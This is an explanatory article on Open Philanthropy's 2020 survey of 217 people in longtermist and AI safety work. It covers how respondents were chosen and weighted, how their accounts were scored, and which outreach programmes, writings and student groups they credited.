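# Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of what influenced longtermist and AI safety careers

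## What was the survey, and whom did it ask?

Between September and November 2020, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people who worked, or were considering working, on risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and a few related causes. Its staff wanted to know what had led these people to the causes, and in particular how much they had been influenced by student groups, career advice, conferences and writings intended to attract people. Eli Rose published part of the results in seven posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in August and September 2021. In the first, *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose writes that the ultimate purpose was to make better-informed grants to support such people and increase their number.

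Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. People who accept both tend to look for the few things that could end civilisation or permanently cripple it, and they usually put advanced AI and engineered pandemics near the top of the list. The rationalist movement, which grew up around the website LessWrong and focuses on thinking clearly, overlaps with both. For the survey, Rose and Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grantmaking in this area, coined the phrase "EA/EA-adjacent ideas". It meant a cluster of ideas, then ten to fifteen years old, about putting a substantial part of one's resources and a good deal of thought into doing as much good as possible. The phrase includes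 longtermism and the parts of rationalism that concern improving the world, but not older utilitarian writing such as John Stuart Mill's.

### A funder short of people

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and it says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 2020, the year of the survey, it recommended over $200 million in grants, according to its co-founder Karnofsky in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. The money went to fields including criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, AI risk and effective altruism.

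Zabel's programme worked on longtermist problems indirectly, by funding community-building, meaning efforts to bring people into a field and help them contribute. It did so because of what Zabel and Rose (2022), in *Open Phil's longtermist EA movement-building team is hiring*, describe as a "funding overhang", in which the available money could have paid for much more longtermist work than anyone was doing, while important projects struggled to find suitable staff. Its grantees included 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups. Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) reports commitments of about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. The programme later became Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*,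 and by 2025 it was giving away over $150 million a year, according to Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026).

It is hard to tell whether grants of this kind work, because they are meant to produce careers, which take years to develop and have many causes, most of which no grantee ever sees. Zabel recalls spending much more time in the past on how to tell whether an opportunity in this area met the bar for funding. Asking people whose careers had turned out well was one way to get evidence. The survey was also the grantmakers' own check on the field they funded, as Karnofsky notes that the organisation had put its separate impact-evaluation work on hold.

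Morgan Davis began the project with Zabel in early 2020, before Rose joined the organisation. Rose, who now directs the programme, built on that work, designed the questionnaire with Zabel and wrote the report. Zabel managed the project, and Bastian Stern checked the data and analysis. They took advice on the design from leaders of some of the organisations the questionnaire would ask about. These organisations included 80,000 Hours; CEA; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety; the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning; and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

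### How a name got on the list

Nobody could take the survey without an invitation. Zabel and Rose began by asking advisers in several fields to recommend people. The fields included technical AI safety, applied AI work, biosecurity, research on emerging technologies, "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) and community-building itself. They picked advisers who knew many people in their field and whose judgement of people they trusted. The person they had in mind met four criteria:

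1. The person did, or was interested in doing, "longtermist priority work". This was a loose term for whatever Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff saw as high-priority, in practice mostly work on AI risk, biosecurity and community-building.
2. The funder's staff or their advisers thought the person's career had a high expected value, in other words that it would do a great deal of good on average across the ways it might go.
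3. That opinion had risen substantially since mid-2017. Perhaps they had not known of the person before, perhaps the person had not been involved, or perhaps they had simply come to think more of the person's prospects.
4. The person knew EA/EA-adjacent ideas and circles well enough, or had close enough ties to someone in them, not to find such a searching questionnaire strange.

Advisers got two rules of thumb for the second criterion's threshold. They should be ready to spend at least a few hours a year giving the person a substantial, though not exceptional, amount of help. They should also be willing to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop some magical force from barring the person from the field for ever. Two advisers with the same opinion of a candidate could still apply the second rule differently, because they might disagree about how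 much good $150,000 does at their second-favourite organisation. Rose expected advisers to apply the standard in quite different ways, and accepted that there was a lot of noise in who got in.

Zabel then reviewed the recommendations, using her own judgement and the opinions of a few other advisers and colleagues. A few of the people invited did not meet all four criteria, some of them because they came in by other routes. 80,000 Hours and CFAR also used the questionnaire for their own evaluations, but Rose left those answers out of the results because those respondents had not necessarily passed the same selection.

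Invitations went out by email, where possible from someone the recipient knew. Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded (about 90%). Each respondent could take $200 or direct it to a charity. The estimate in the invitation was two hours, but Rose later guessed that the survey took closer to three, and many people seem to have needed more than one sitting. Its length was by far the most common complaint.

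### Who answered

Rose sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to aim for in the medium term, based on their stated career plans and what Open Philanthropy already knew about them. AI had three categories: technical work, policy, and everything else, which included forecasting and some staff at AI companies. Other categories covered broader government policy on longtermist topics, community-building, academic research on global priorities, and big-picture research like that done at FHI and Open Philanthropy. About 15% of respondents had clear interests or experience in two or more causes, and Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, calls many of the resulting placements arguable. The "unsure" category was large, partly because the respondents were fairly young, and Rose could not tell whether some of the people in it would end up in longtermist work at all. The survey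 therefore included some promising people who had hardly begun the careers it was meant to explain.

Of the respondents, 39% held a doctorate or were working towards one, and 68% had studied a STEM subject, counting biology, engineering and computer science but not economics. Weighting respondents by Open Philanthropy's private guess at the value of their careers raises the STEM share to 75%. About 45% of Harvard undergraduates majored in STEM subjects in 2015. Some 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, according to a list Rose made by averaging two published rankings. The list is debatable, but adding Berkeley, the most plausible single change, raises the figure only to 66%. Counting only undergraduate study, the share is 44%, about three times that in the broader 2019 survey of effective altruists.

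Among undergraduate institutions, MIT supplied 7% of respondents and Oxford and Cambridge 8% each, although MIT had roughly 4,500 undergraduates and the other two about 12,000 each. An MIT undergraduate was therefore about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one from Oxford or Cambridge. Yale's rate was close to MIT's, and Harvard's and Stanford's were close to Oxford's. The 7% and 8% figures each represent only some 15 to 17 people, so they are weak evidence. In the 2019 survey of effective altruists, Oxford and Cambridge were much further ahead. Rose suspects that the difference comes from how respondents were selected, whom the funder knew, or the focus on longtermists, but is not sure how.

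### What the selection does to the answers

The survey's response rate was 90%, which is very high for a questionnaire this long. Only 25 people did not reply, so non-response is unlikely to have skewed the results much. Rose suspected that people close to the EA community were more likely to reply and very busy people less likely, and the non-respondents did look a little more like people on the fringes of the funder's network.

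The larger exclusion happened earlier, when the advisers thought of names. A researcher doing excellent work where no adviser had friends was never invited, and so does not count as a non-respondent. Rose thinks the people the survey sought are so rare that the respondents make up a substantial fraction of them. That may well be right, but there is no independent count to check it against, because who belongs to the group depends partly on the advisers' opinion. The closest figure is an estimate, which Zabel and Rose cite, that 2,000 to 3,000 people worldwide would call themselves significantly engaged with effective altruism. That group overlaps with the survey's target but is not the same, and it is about ten times the size of the invitation list.

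Some of the advisers also worked at organisations that respondents would be asked about, which Rose acknowledges as a possible source of bias. For example, an adviser whose employer runs workshops will know many people who attended them. If the adviser recommends those people and they credit the workshops, the employer scores well partly because one of its staff was an adviser. The published posts don't show which adviser recommended which respondent, so the size of this effect is unknown. It should be smaller for a book, because its readers have no particular reason to know the adviser.

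The third criterion was meant to identify people whom outreach had affected since mid-2017, because the funder cared most about its grantees' recent work, but it partly failed. The median respondent had first met EA or EA-adjacent ideas in 2015, and Rose inferred that people typically took two to four years after that to come to an adviser's notice. (Similarly, in the broader survey of effective altruists, only about a quarter of the most engaged had joined after 2017.) Long-standing figures mostly didn't meet the third criterion, and the newest arrivals had not had time to become known, which left a group in between. Rose thinks, without clean data, that most of the recorded impacts happened between 2015 and 2018.

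This matters for interpreting the scores, because a programme that started in 2019 would score badly however good it was, as would one whose best years came before 2015. For example, about 2% of Rose's respondents had first heard of these ideas through a podcast, compared with about 7% in the broader survey of the same year. But the figure was only 3% among people in the broader survey who had got involved before 2017, so much of the gap seems to reflect when people got involved.

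### The open survey of the same year

That broader survey is the annual EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs, and it differs greatly from Open Philanthropy's. Anyone with the public link could take the 2020 edition until the end of that year. *Please Take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020) gives an estimated time of 20 minutes for the main section and offers a single prize of $500 for one randomly chosen respondent to donate. The survey collected 2,166 valid responses, about ten times as many as Rose and Zabel had.

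Recruiting through an open link also distorts a sample. Nobody knows the true make-up of the EA community, so it's impossible to tell how representative the open survey's respondents were. The *EA Survey 2020* report on engagement says less engaged people are probably less likely to take part. Even so, Rose's respondents were much more engaged than those in the open survey, on a five-point scale that both teams worded identically to allow the comparison. Open Philanthropy had chosen people for their interest in longtermist work, whereas respondents to the open survey gave global poverty the highest average rating, with AI risk in the group behind it, according to the *EA Survey 2020* report on causes. The open survey is the better guide to how people in general find effective altruism. But it could reveal little about what influenced the couple of hundred people Open Philanthropy most wanted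 more of, and 20 minutes was too short for them to give their life stories.

### What stayed private

The public posts contain only part of the results. Respondents answered questions about 34 named organisations, writings and meeting places, and Rose published only the ten highest under each way of scoring them. Rose's stated worry was that a low score would hurt an organisation's reputation more than the evidence justified, since few readers would know how the funder had chosen respondents or when each programme had been most active. That worry is reasonable given the time window just described. Rose also left out some results to protect respondents' privacy, and others because they had no bearing on the main conclusions or because publishing them seemed to have other downsides.

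Outsiders therefore cannot check the analysis. Rose says the public version is meant to convey the main lessons and how the team reached them, and does not give readers enough to do their own analysis, though reasonable people looking at the raw data might disagree with some of the conclusions. Rethink Priorities also released no dataset that year, explaining that the anonymising needed to protect people had made earlier public versions too imprecise for others to replicate many of its analyses. The problem is presumably worse with 217 people, many of whom know one another. Open Philanthropy kept a fuller, non-public version, and anyone who thought it would help their work could write to Rose or Zabel, who offered to discuss sharing more but guaranteed nothing.

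## How did it turn people's stories into scores?

Respondents first wrote a short account of how they had come to longtermist work. Rose and Zabel then asked them in several ways what had helped them to do more good, and drew four measures from the answers. Two use unprompted answers, given without a list to choose from, and two use prompted answers, given after respondents saw the names of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places ("influences"). The four measures produce different enough rankings that it matters which one a reader uses.

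### The open questions

Rose and Zabel first asked respondents to think back over their lives from the age of 11 and say what had significantly increased their expected positive impact, compared with people who started out much like them, such as siblings or school friends. Respondents whose siblings had also gone to university, for example, were not supposed to list going to university. Separate prompts covered the teenage years, the years since, people the respondent had dealt with directly, and anything left over. Rose and Zabel told respondents to consider a wide range of influences, to look beyond effective altruism, and not to worry yet about whether something else would have had the same effect.

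Rose read all of this and tagged each mention of a particular person or influence. *Mentions in free text*, the simplest of the four measures, is the percentage of respondents who mentioned a given item. It doesn't reflect how much the item mattered, so a book that changed someone's career counts the same as a conference they vaguely enjoyed. A complaint would also count, though people seldom complained when asked what had helped. But the measure draws on much more material than any list of favourites, and it can pick up something that helped many people a little.

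Respondents then chose the four things from their own answers that had mattered most, their "top factors". About 20 people who tested early versions chose five, and so got an extra vote. This produced 867 listings, which varied widely and included "Medical school" and "Generally altruistic mindset". Only about 38% named a specific person or one of the 34 influences. Rose estimates that 45–50% were clearly related to effective altruism or neighbouring communities, but some of those were answers like "EA community", which can't be credited to any single organisation. An influence's *share of top-factor listings* is its number of listings divided by the total for all answers, including those unrelated to effective altruism, so even the most successful influences have small percentages.

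Scoring the free-text answers required deciding what each one referred to. "Finding 80K online" and "80,000 Hours" are plainly the same thing, but other answers named two things, and Rose usually gave each of them half a listing. If a respondent listed 80,000 Hours' coaching, half went to the organisation and half to the coach. MIRI and CFAR got half each for the AI safety workshops and summer programmes they ran together. Anna Salamon, who recommended that ratio, co-founded CFAR and so had an interest in it, though an even split is hard to object to.

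The larger problem with top factors is that the listings are spread thinly across many influences. The influences that ranked third, fourth and fifth before weighting were each listed by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, so a handful of people choosing differently could reorder the table.

### The table of 34 influences

The survey next presented a long table of influences and asked how each had affected the respondent. "Slightly helped" scored 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10. The three corresponding degrees of hindrance scored −1, −3 and −10, and a neutral effect or no significant contact scored 0. Respondents could tick more than one answer, and Rose averaged the scores, so "slightly hindered" together with "helped" gave (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1. An influence's *impact points* are the sum of everyone's ratings of it. Rose reports them as a share of the points that all influences received,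 including any influences that respondents wrote in themselves.

The 1–3–10 scale is a judgement, and Rose accepts that others might choose differently. Under it, an influence that helped 100 people slightly scores the same as one that helped ten people a lot. If the three steps were worth 1, 2 and 3, the first would score 100 and the second 30. The scale also cannot record that one influence mattered a hundred times as much as another to the same person.

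Respondents could use "helped a lot" and "hindered a lot" no more than three times each. This limit was meant to make different people's ratings more comparable, but it does so only partly. Someone who ticks "helped a lot" three times and "helped" ten times gives 60 points, while someone who ticks "helped a lot" once and leaves the rest blank gives 10. The calculation does not correct for this, so enthusiastic raters affect the scores more.

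Only impact points, out of the four measures, subtract harm. This made little difference because negative ratings supplied less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. The table also had a column for how people felt about each influence, where they were encouraged to criticise on gut feeling alone. Rose used this column and the one for effects to calculate how often feelings and effects were positive, leaving out neutral answers. These percentages measure how common a reaction was but not how strong, and Rose keeps them separate from the measures of impact.

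After completing the table, respondents named the three influences that had helped them most. The *share of top-influence listings* is calculated in the same way as the share for top factors, but the listings cover only influences, not factors such as upbringing. Respondents could write in their own answers, which made up 6% of the listings. The measure leaves out any influence that a person would have ranked below third. Organisations scored about ten percentage points higher on this measure than on impact points or top factors, and Rose could not explain why.

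Even the tick-box answers involved some judgement. To score individual student and local groups, Rose compared 155 people's ratings with the rest of what they had written and changed eight of the ratings. For example, Rose lowered one from "helped" to "slightly helped" because the group played little part in the respondent's own story. That reason seems sound, and eight changes are too few to matter much, but another reader of the same stories might have changed different ratings.

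### Whose answers counted for more

Every measure has an unweighted version, in which all respondents count equally, and a version weighted by Open Philanthropy's guess at the altruistic value of each respondent's career from a longtermist point of view. The argument for weighting is that the funder cared about effects on the world, and the same help does more good if it goes to someone who will achieve more with it. Weighting can also show whether a programme is unusually good or bad at helping the most promising people, which a headcount would miss.

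Rose and Zabel asked the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a panel that advised the funder on grants, and a few internal advisers to help set the weights. The project team took each person's basic CV and career plans from the survey and collected comments from advisers who knew them. One adviser then gave a number to all 217 people, usually without knowing much about them. The other advisers entered their own numbers where they disagreed, and anyone could revise theirs after discussion. The team adjusted the advisers' numbers to make them comparable, then averaged them. Two people with a weight of 50 were supposed to represent as much expected value as one with a weight of 100. Most respondents were below 100, and a few were far above it. Six people who worked at Open Philanthropy or were close to it all got the same weight, to avoid the awkwardness of ranking them.

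An invented example shows what weighting can do. Suppose Ana has a weight of 10 and Ben a weight of 80, and they rate two influences, X and Y:

| | Weight | Points for X | Points for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Ben | 80 | 1 | 3 |
| Unweighted total | | 11 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 10 × 10 + 80 × 1 = 180 | 10 × 1 + 80 × 3 = 250 |

Without weights, X has 11 of the 15 points, or 73%. With weights, Y leads with 250 of 430, or 58%. Ana says X helped her a lot, but Ben's mild preference for Y outweighs that because the funder expects eight times as much from his career.

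In the real data, the weighted and unweighted versions usually agreed fairly well. OpenAI was the clearest exception, doing very well with weights and substantially worse without them. Its employees tended to have high weights and to say that OpenAI had increased their positive impact. Rose adds that in some cases the credit might more accurately go to individuals or small teams within the company. The answers date from before a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, a rival AI company.

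The accuracy of OpenAI's score therefore depends heavily on whether working there was as valuable as the funder's advisers thought. The advisers judged people partly from their CVs, so a job at OpenAI may have raised a person's weight, which multiplied the credit that person gave to OpenAI. Someone who thinks such companies make AI more dangerous would want much lower weights for these respondents, perhaps negative ones. Because the weights are private, outsiders cannot replace them with their own.

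Weighting can still be reasonable for Open Philanthropy, which has to rely on its own judgement when it spends money. Rose recommends the weighted figures only to readers who trust that judgement and want to know about impact on the world rather than on people in the community. But Open Philanthropy had already used its view of a valuable career to decide whom to invite, and the weights apply a similar view again. They also favour people who had been in the field long enough to do something impressive. Newcomers were harder to judge, so the advisers' guesses about them stayed closer to the average.

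Rose says the numbers are rough, and that by the time the results came out the team would have given some individuals meaningfully different weights. The team repeated the analysis without anyone whose weight was 25 or less, roughly the bottom 30%, who were mostly the people it knew least about. The main results hardly changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because those respondents had the least influence on the weighted results to begin with. Leaving out the few people with very large weights would have been a harder test, but the published posts don't report one.

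### Prompted against unprompted answers

The four measures ranked some influences very differently, though they should have produced much the same order if they were all good estimates of the same thing. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second on the prompted measures, where people had the list in front of them, but 13th or 15th on the unprompted ones. Local and student groups came first or joint first on the unprompted measures but fourth or seventh on the prompted ones.

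Rose advises readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's own rank, because respondents may have been crediting it for funding other items on the list, and because they knew it would see their answers with their names attached. But their names were attached to the unprompted answers too, so the lack of anonymity can explain the gap only if people find it harder to be lukewarm about a funder when it asks about itself directly, which seems quite likely.

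Individual respondents also gave inconsistent answers. Someone who lists an organisation among the four most important things in their life should also list it among their top three influences, unless three others ranked higher. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had listed one influence as a top factor, then later passed it over for another that had not been among their top factors. Some of this is probably due to fatigue, since people were well into a very long form that asked them to imagine how their lives would otherwise have gone.

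Rose is more suspicious of the prompted answers, because someone asked whether an organisation helped them may, without noticing, answer the easier question of whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of real influences they had forgotten. And even the unprompted answers were somewhat prompted, because everyone knew who was running the survey and what it was about.

Rose could not say which kind of answer was more accurate, and so recommends giving all four measures about equal weight. Since there are two of each kind, prompted and unprompted answers then count about equally. That is reasonable given the uncertainty, but the four measures are not independent checks. The top factors come from the same brainstorming as the free-text mentions, and people chose their top three influences just after rating the whole table. An influence that does well under both kinds of question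 should reassure a reader more. According to Asya Bergal, the funder's similar 2023 survey also used a variety of prompts, so it evidently still saw value in asking in more than one way.

### Doing without significance tests

Rose ran no significance tests and relied mostly on averages, graphs and what people had written. No question had more than 217 answers, and many had fewer. Rose, who claims no expertise in statistics, preferred simple, transparent methods. Rose also thought it was worth knowing if just five respondents said something had meaningfully affected them, whether or not this pointed to a larger trend.

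A commenter said under the post that the survey had more statistical power (a better chance of detecting real differences) than its size suggested, because each person rated so many things. If 200 people rate ten things each, there are 2,000 data points, and an analyst can adjust for some people rating more generously than others. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, explains the principle. If people's answers to two questions are uncorrelated, asking 20 people both questions is like asking 40 people one question each. If the answers are positively correlated, a difference between them is easier to detect, because subtracting one of a person's ratings from the other cancels out that person's generosity. With a correlation of 0.5, 217 people who rate both influences give as precise a comparison as two separate groups of 434 people each.

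The commenter is right about impact points, at least where enough people had come across both of the influences being compared. Rose could have estimated whether the fourth-place influence was distinguishable from the seventh. Repeated ratings help less with top factors, because so few people listed any one factor.

Weighting also reduces precision. A standard formula for the effective number of respondents is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For Ana and Ben, that gives 8,100 / 6,500, or about 1.25 people instead of two. Weighting must also have lowered the effective number of respondents among the 217, given how large a few of the weights were, but we can't calculate by how much without the private numbers.

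The commenter agreed with Rose that the survey had reached much of a small population. David Moss, principal research director at Rethink Priorities, also discussed representativeness in Toby Tremlett's forum thread *What posts are you thinking about writing?* (2025). Moss proposed writing a guide to interpreting this survey and the open EA Survey because he had seen plain factual mistakes about them mislead decision-makers. He also reported that the two surveys seem to produce very similar results when the comparison includes only the EA Survey's highly engaged longtermists. He gave no figures, but if he is right, the broad pattern of the results does not depend much on how Open Philanthropy picked its respondents.

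## What did it find about outreach programmes?

About half of the factors respondents credited for their impact had no clear link to effective altruism. These included "my mom", a supportive family and an open-minded temperament. Of the 867 top-factor listings, 45–50% did have a clear link. To reach that estimate, Open Philanthropy started with the 38% that named a person or a listed influence, then added about 11% that clearly concerned the movement but named nobody in particular. Rose then subtracted up to five percentage points for named people from outside effective altruism circles.

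The survey's design probably favoured the movement, which received half the credit. The question largely excluded talent and schooling, so respondents had fewer other things to credit. Open Philanthropy also picked people partly because they knew EA or EA-adjacent ideas, so it would rarely have invited a virologist who came to biosecurity through medicine and had never met an effective altruist. The movement's share would presumably be lower among everyone who works on pandemics or AI risk.

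### Organisations, writings and people

Among the 34 influences, organisations got 60–70% of the credit, writings 20–30%, and meeting places (which include online forums, student groups and local groups) 10–20%, depending on the measure. The top-factor question also let respondents name individuals they had dealt with directly. When Open Philanthropy includes these people, the split is roughly 40% organisations, 30% people, 15% writings and 10% meeting places. That puts people at about 12% of all 867 listings, compared with about 15% for all the organisations together.

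Some individuals who are not mainly known for their writing did as well on this measure as whole organisations or the collected works of well-known authors. They did this by, for example, giving advice or introducing people to each other. Rose considers this result weaker than the others, because only the unprompted questions allow a comparison between people and organisations.

The categories also overlap in ways the percentages don't show. 80,000 Hours counts as an organisation, but much of what it offered was writing, and all the respondents who first encountered these ideas through it did so on its website. Most of CEA's impact points came from its conferences, EA Global and the smaller EAGx events, which could also count as meeting places. If Rose had classified the website as writing and the conferences as meeting places, the organisations' lead would have shrunk. The split is therefore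 weak evidence about whether funders achieve more by supporting writing or events.

### The leading influences

Seven influences scored well on most of the measures. They were 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and student groups, FHI, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI and wrote *Superintelligence*; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote many of LessWrong's best-known essays; and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose argument that people in rich countries should give much more to the poor long predates effective altruism. Rose concludes that some individuals' writing mattered as much to respondents as whole organisations did, or more. The scores are not adjusted for size or cost, and keeping a book in print costs far less than paying an organisation's staff.

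OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong made up a second tier, matching or beating the first seven on some measures and doing much worse on others. OpenAI got its credit from employing respondents, and CFAR from its own workshops and the AI safety programmes it ran with MIRI. LessWrong's place depended partly on how Open Philanthropy defined the categories, because respondents were supposed to rate Yudkowsky's essays separately from the site that hosted them. Someone who went to LessWrong mainly to read Yudkowsky would have given the site itself little credit.

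Rose found no major influence missing from the list of 34. The closest to one was *Wait But Why*, a popular blog with long posts on superintelligent AI and careers, which mattered to just a few respondents. A few of the listed influences mattered to hardly anyone.

The open EA Survey of the same year is a partial check on this ranking. In *EA Survey 2020*, Rethink Priorities asked people to choose from a fixed list up to three things that had most influenced their personal ability to have a positive impact. Respondents chose personal contacts most often (38.7%), followed by the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%), GiveWell (32.1%), local groups (25.6%), books (21.5%) and the 80,000 Hours podcast (20.6%). The high rankings of contacts, 80,000 Hours and groups fit Rose's results well.

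Rethink Priorities' 38.7% is a share of respondents, while Rose's 12% is a share of listings, so the two results are closer than they look. Twelve per cent of 867 listings is about 104 mentions of specific people, or roughly one for every two of Rose's respondents. Some respondents presumably named more than one person, so the share who named anyone was probably below half, not far from 38.7%.

The two surveys differ most on GiveWell, which came third in the open survey but is in neither of Rose's tiers. This is unsurprising, since GiveWell mostly recommends charities that help the world's poor and Rose's respondents were longtermists. In *EA Survey 2020*, less engaged people were more likely to choose GiveWell, while highly engaged people were more likely to choose contacts, groups, conferences and 80,000 Hours' website and one-to-one advice. The open survey's results are therefore closer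 to Rose's among more engaged respondents, as one would expect from Moss's unpublished comparison.

Rethink Priorities also tested whether 80,000 Hours scored highly because it had advertised the survey. A quarter of respondents came through a link from 80,000 Hours. The *EA Survey 2020* report on how people get involved shows that excluding them lowers the share who called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved in effective altruism from about 50% to about 45%, still the highest figure for any source. This overcorrects, because people whom 80,000 Hours influenced a lot are also more likely to follow its links. A similar test of Open Philanthropy's results would be useful, recalculating each organisation's score without the respondents its own staff had recommended.

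### A flatter spread than expected

Open Philanthropy reports that the best-scoring influences got about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and that none got more than 10% of the total. The average share among the 34 influences was about 3%, so the top one got at most three or four times the average. Every influence had a positive score. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel would have thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had done more than 100 times as much for respondents as the rest, in which case a funder should have put most of its effort into finding those few.

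The scoring made some of this flatness likely. "Helped a lot" was worth only ten times as much as "slightly helped", so, ignoring negative ratings, one influence could score 100 times as much as another only if at least ten times as many people credited it. But the points scale can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four measures don't use it, and Rose found that "100 times" didn't describe the spread of scores well on any of the four.

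The choice of which influences to ask about matters more. Open Philanthropy asked about things it already expected to be important, and a list that included every short-lived reading group and failed website would have had far more scores near zero. The result is good evidence that no one or two of the well-known programmes accounted for nearly all the influence, but much weaker evidence about the full range of things a grantmaker might fund, or about how much good each did per dollar.

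### Student groups

On the top-factor question, respondents named local and student groups far more often than any other influence on the list. University groups again came first in the unprompted answers in 2023, according to Asya Bergal. Of the 217 respondents, 155 reported some contact with a group, and they mentioned 66 different groups. Most were university or city groups, and a few focused on a topic such as AI safety. Rose left rationalist meetups out of this analysis, although they were one of the 34 influences.

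Open Philanthropy divided the groups' impact points as follows:

| | Share of points | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The 56 groups outside the top ten shared 37% of the unweighted points, an average of well under 1% each. The Harvard figure combines four groups, the best known of which is for undergraduates.

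Some of this concentration reflects who took the survey. Groups at the top 15 universities had more chances to receive credit because 61% of Rose's respondents had studied there. Even so, they received 88% of the points given to university groups, more than that figure alone would predict. Weighting raises their share of all group points from 56% to 61%, but it raises the share of other university groups more, from 8% to 15%, and lowers the share of all remaining groups from 36% to 24%. Berkeley, which narrowly missed Rose's list, accounts for about four of the 15 percentage points.

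The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard had also existed for much longer than some of the others, which started in 2016 or later and so missed part of the period when most recorded impacts happened. A new group may have scored low simply because it had few graduates by 2020.

A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. People who start an effective altruism group are usually keen already, so the group can't be what first interested them. But some said that running the group had drawn them further into the ideas. Only a few members can have that job, and a typical member might have benefited much less. Open Philanthropy adds that its respondents were probably a small fraction of each group's members.

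Rose thought the uneven scores might mean there was room for much more impact at universities such as Princeton and MIT. But MIT undergraduates were about twice as likely as those at Oxford or Cambridge to end up among the respondents. Perhaps MIT has many suitable students and a stronger group would have found more of them, or perhaps its students were finding their way into this work without much help from a group. The scores fit both explanations, but the case for funding a group at MIT is much better if the first is right.

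### How they first heard

The median respondent first heard of EA or EA-adjacent ideas at age 20, and the mean was about 21. Rose's summary gives the average as 20. Open Philanthropy reports that about 27% had heard of them by 18 and 9% by 16.

Another person was involved in 36% of first contacts (79 of 217), including cases where a friend mentioned something worth reading. Rose also counted the cases where the relationship was central to the introduction, and that share was about ten percentage points lower. If a friend recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, and the respondent then spent months on LessWrong, Rose credited the story. No one person had introduced more than two of the respondents, so no single well-connected recruiter explains the 36%.

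The *EA Survey 2020* report on how people get involved shows that personal contact was also the most common answer in the open survey, at 16.3%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 12.8%. Rose's figure for personal contact was higher, at about 26%. This may be partly because people taking the open survey had to pick one answer from a list, whereas Rose read each person's story and could tag it with up to three sources.

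About 4% of Rose's respondents had first heard of the ideas in a class, usually in philosophy, compared with 2% in the open survey. The difference could easily be due to chance, since a commenter under Open Philanthropy's post gave overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 2.1–7.7% and 1.3–2.5%.

Thirteen respondents (6%) said they had discovered two parts of this community separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later learned that they were connected. Rose suspects the true number is much higher, because the survey didn't ask about it. It is harder to decide how much credit each source deserves for these people, since without one they would probably have arrived through the other.

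### Would younger have been better?

Rose also asked what would have been the best age to hear about these ideas. The mean and median answers were both about 16, four years below the median age at which respondents had heard of them. These figures are approximate because people answered in their own words, which Rose converted to numbers. For instance, "in high school" became 16. Six people said something like "the earlier the better", which Rose arbitrarily counted as 12, and three said age 0. Open Philanthropy reports that leaving out the six raises the median only to 16.5.

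The reasons people gave are more persuasive than the number. Many wished they had known before university because it would have changed what they studied. Some wished they had done their soul-searching earlier and used their time as students better. Others said they already cared about ethics before 16, and a few of them had been disappointed by how little the usual volunteering seemed to achieve.

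Rose called the answers a "meaningful update" in favour of outreach to high-school students, even after allowing for two possible biases. Respondents may want to look like ideal effective altruists who would have been sympathetic at any age. They may also misremember their younger selves as having thought more as they do now.

That seems too generous. Most people who are glad to have found something wish they had found it sooner, whether or not they would have been ready for it. The survey also couldn't reach people who heard about effective altruism at 15, found it off-putting and never came back, so it can't measure the harm that starting early may do. The best evidence for Rose's view is that only three of the respondents who first heard by 18, or about 6%, wished they had heard later. But that group also leaves out anyone who was put off and never came back.

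A careers website would be a cheaper way than a summer programme to tell teenagers choosing subjects that machine learning or biology might be useful. Open Philanthropy asked respondents how to attract people very similar to themselves. The 126 people who answered gave such varied advice that Rose saw no single intervention that everyone wanted.

### Negative reactions

Respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community at about 7.5 out of 10 on average. Rose classed ten of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it. On average, respondents felt negatively about these influences more often than about the others, and more often thought they had been hindered by them. Reports of harm were rarer than negative feelings.

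Some rationalist organisations and writings were exceptions and scored highly, and at least one of the low scores could be chance because so few people expressed any feeling about that influence. Open Philanthropy notes that the lowest-scoring influence was also an exception, as it was outside the rationalist group. Only 17% of the non-neutral feelings about it were positive, whereas many influences scored 100%.

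Yudkowsky's writings, CFAR and LessWrong drew a high rate of complaints but also brought a great deal of benefit. Yudkowsky's writings were in the top tier for impact, and the other two were in the second. The complaints probably include many weak impressions, since Rose had invited gut reactions and the percentages don't reflect how strongly people felt.

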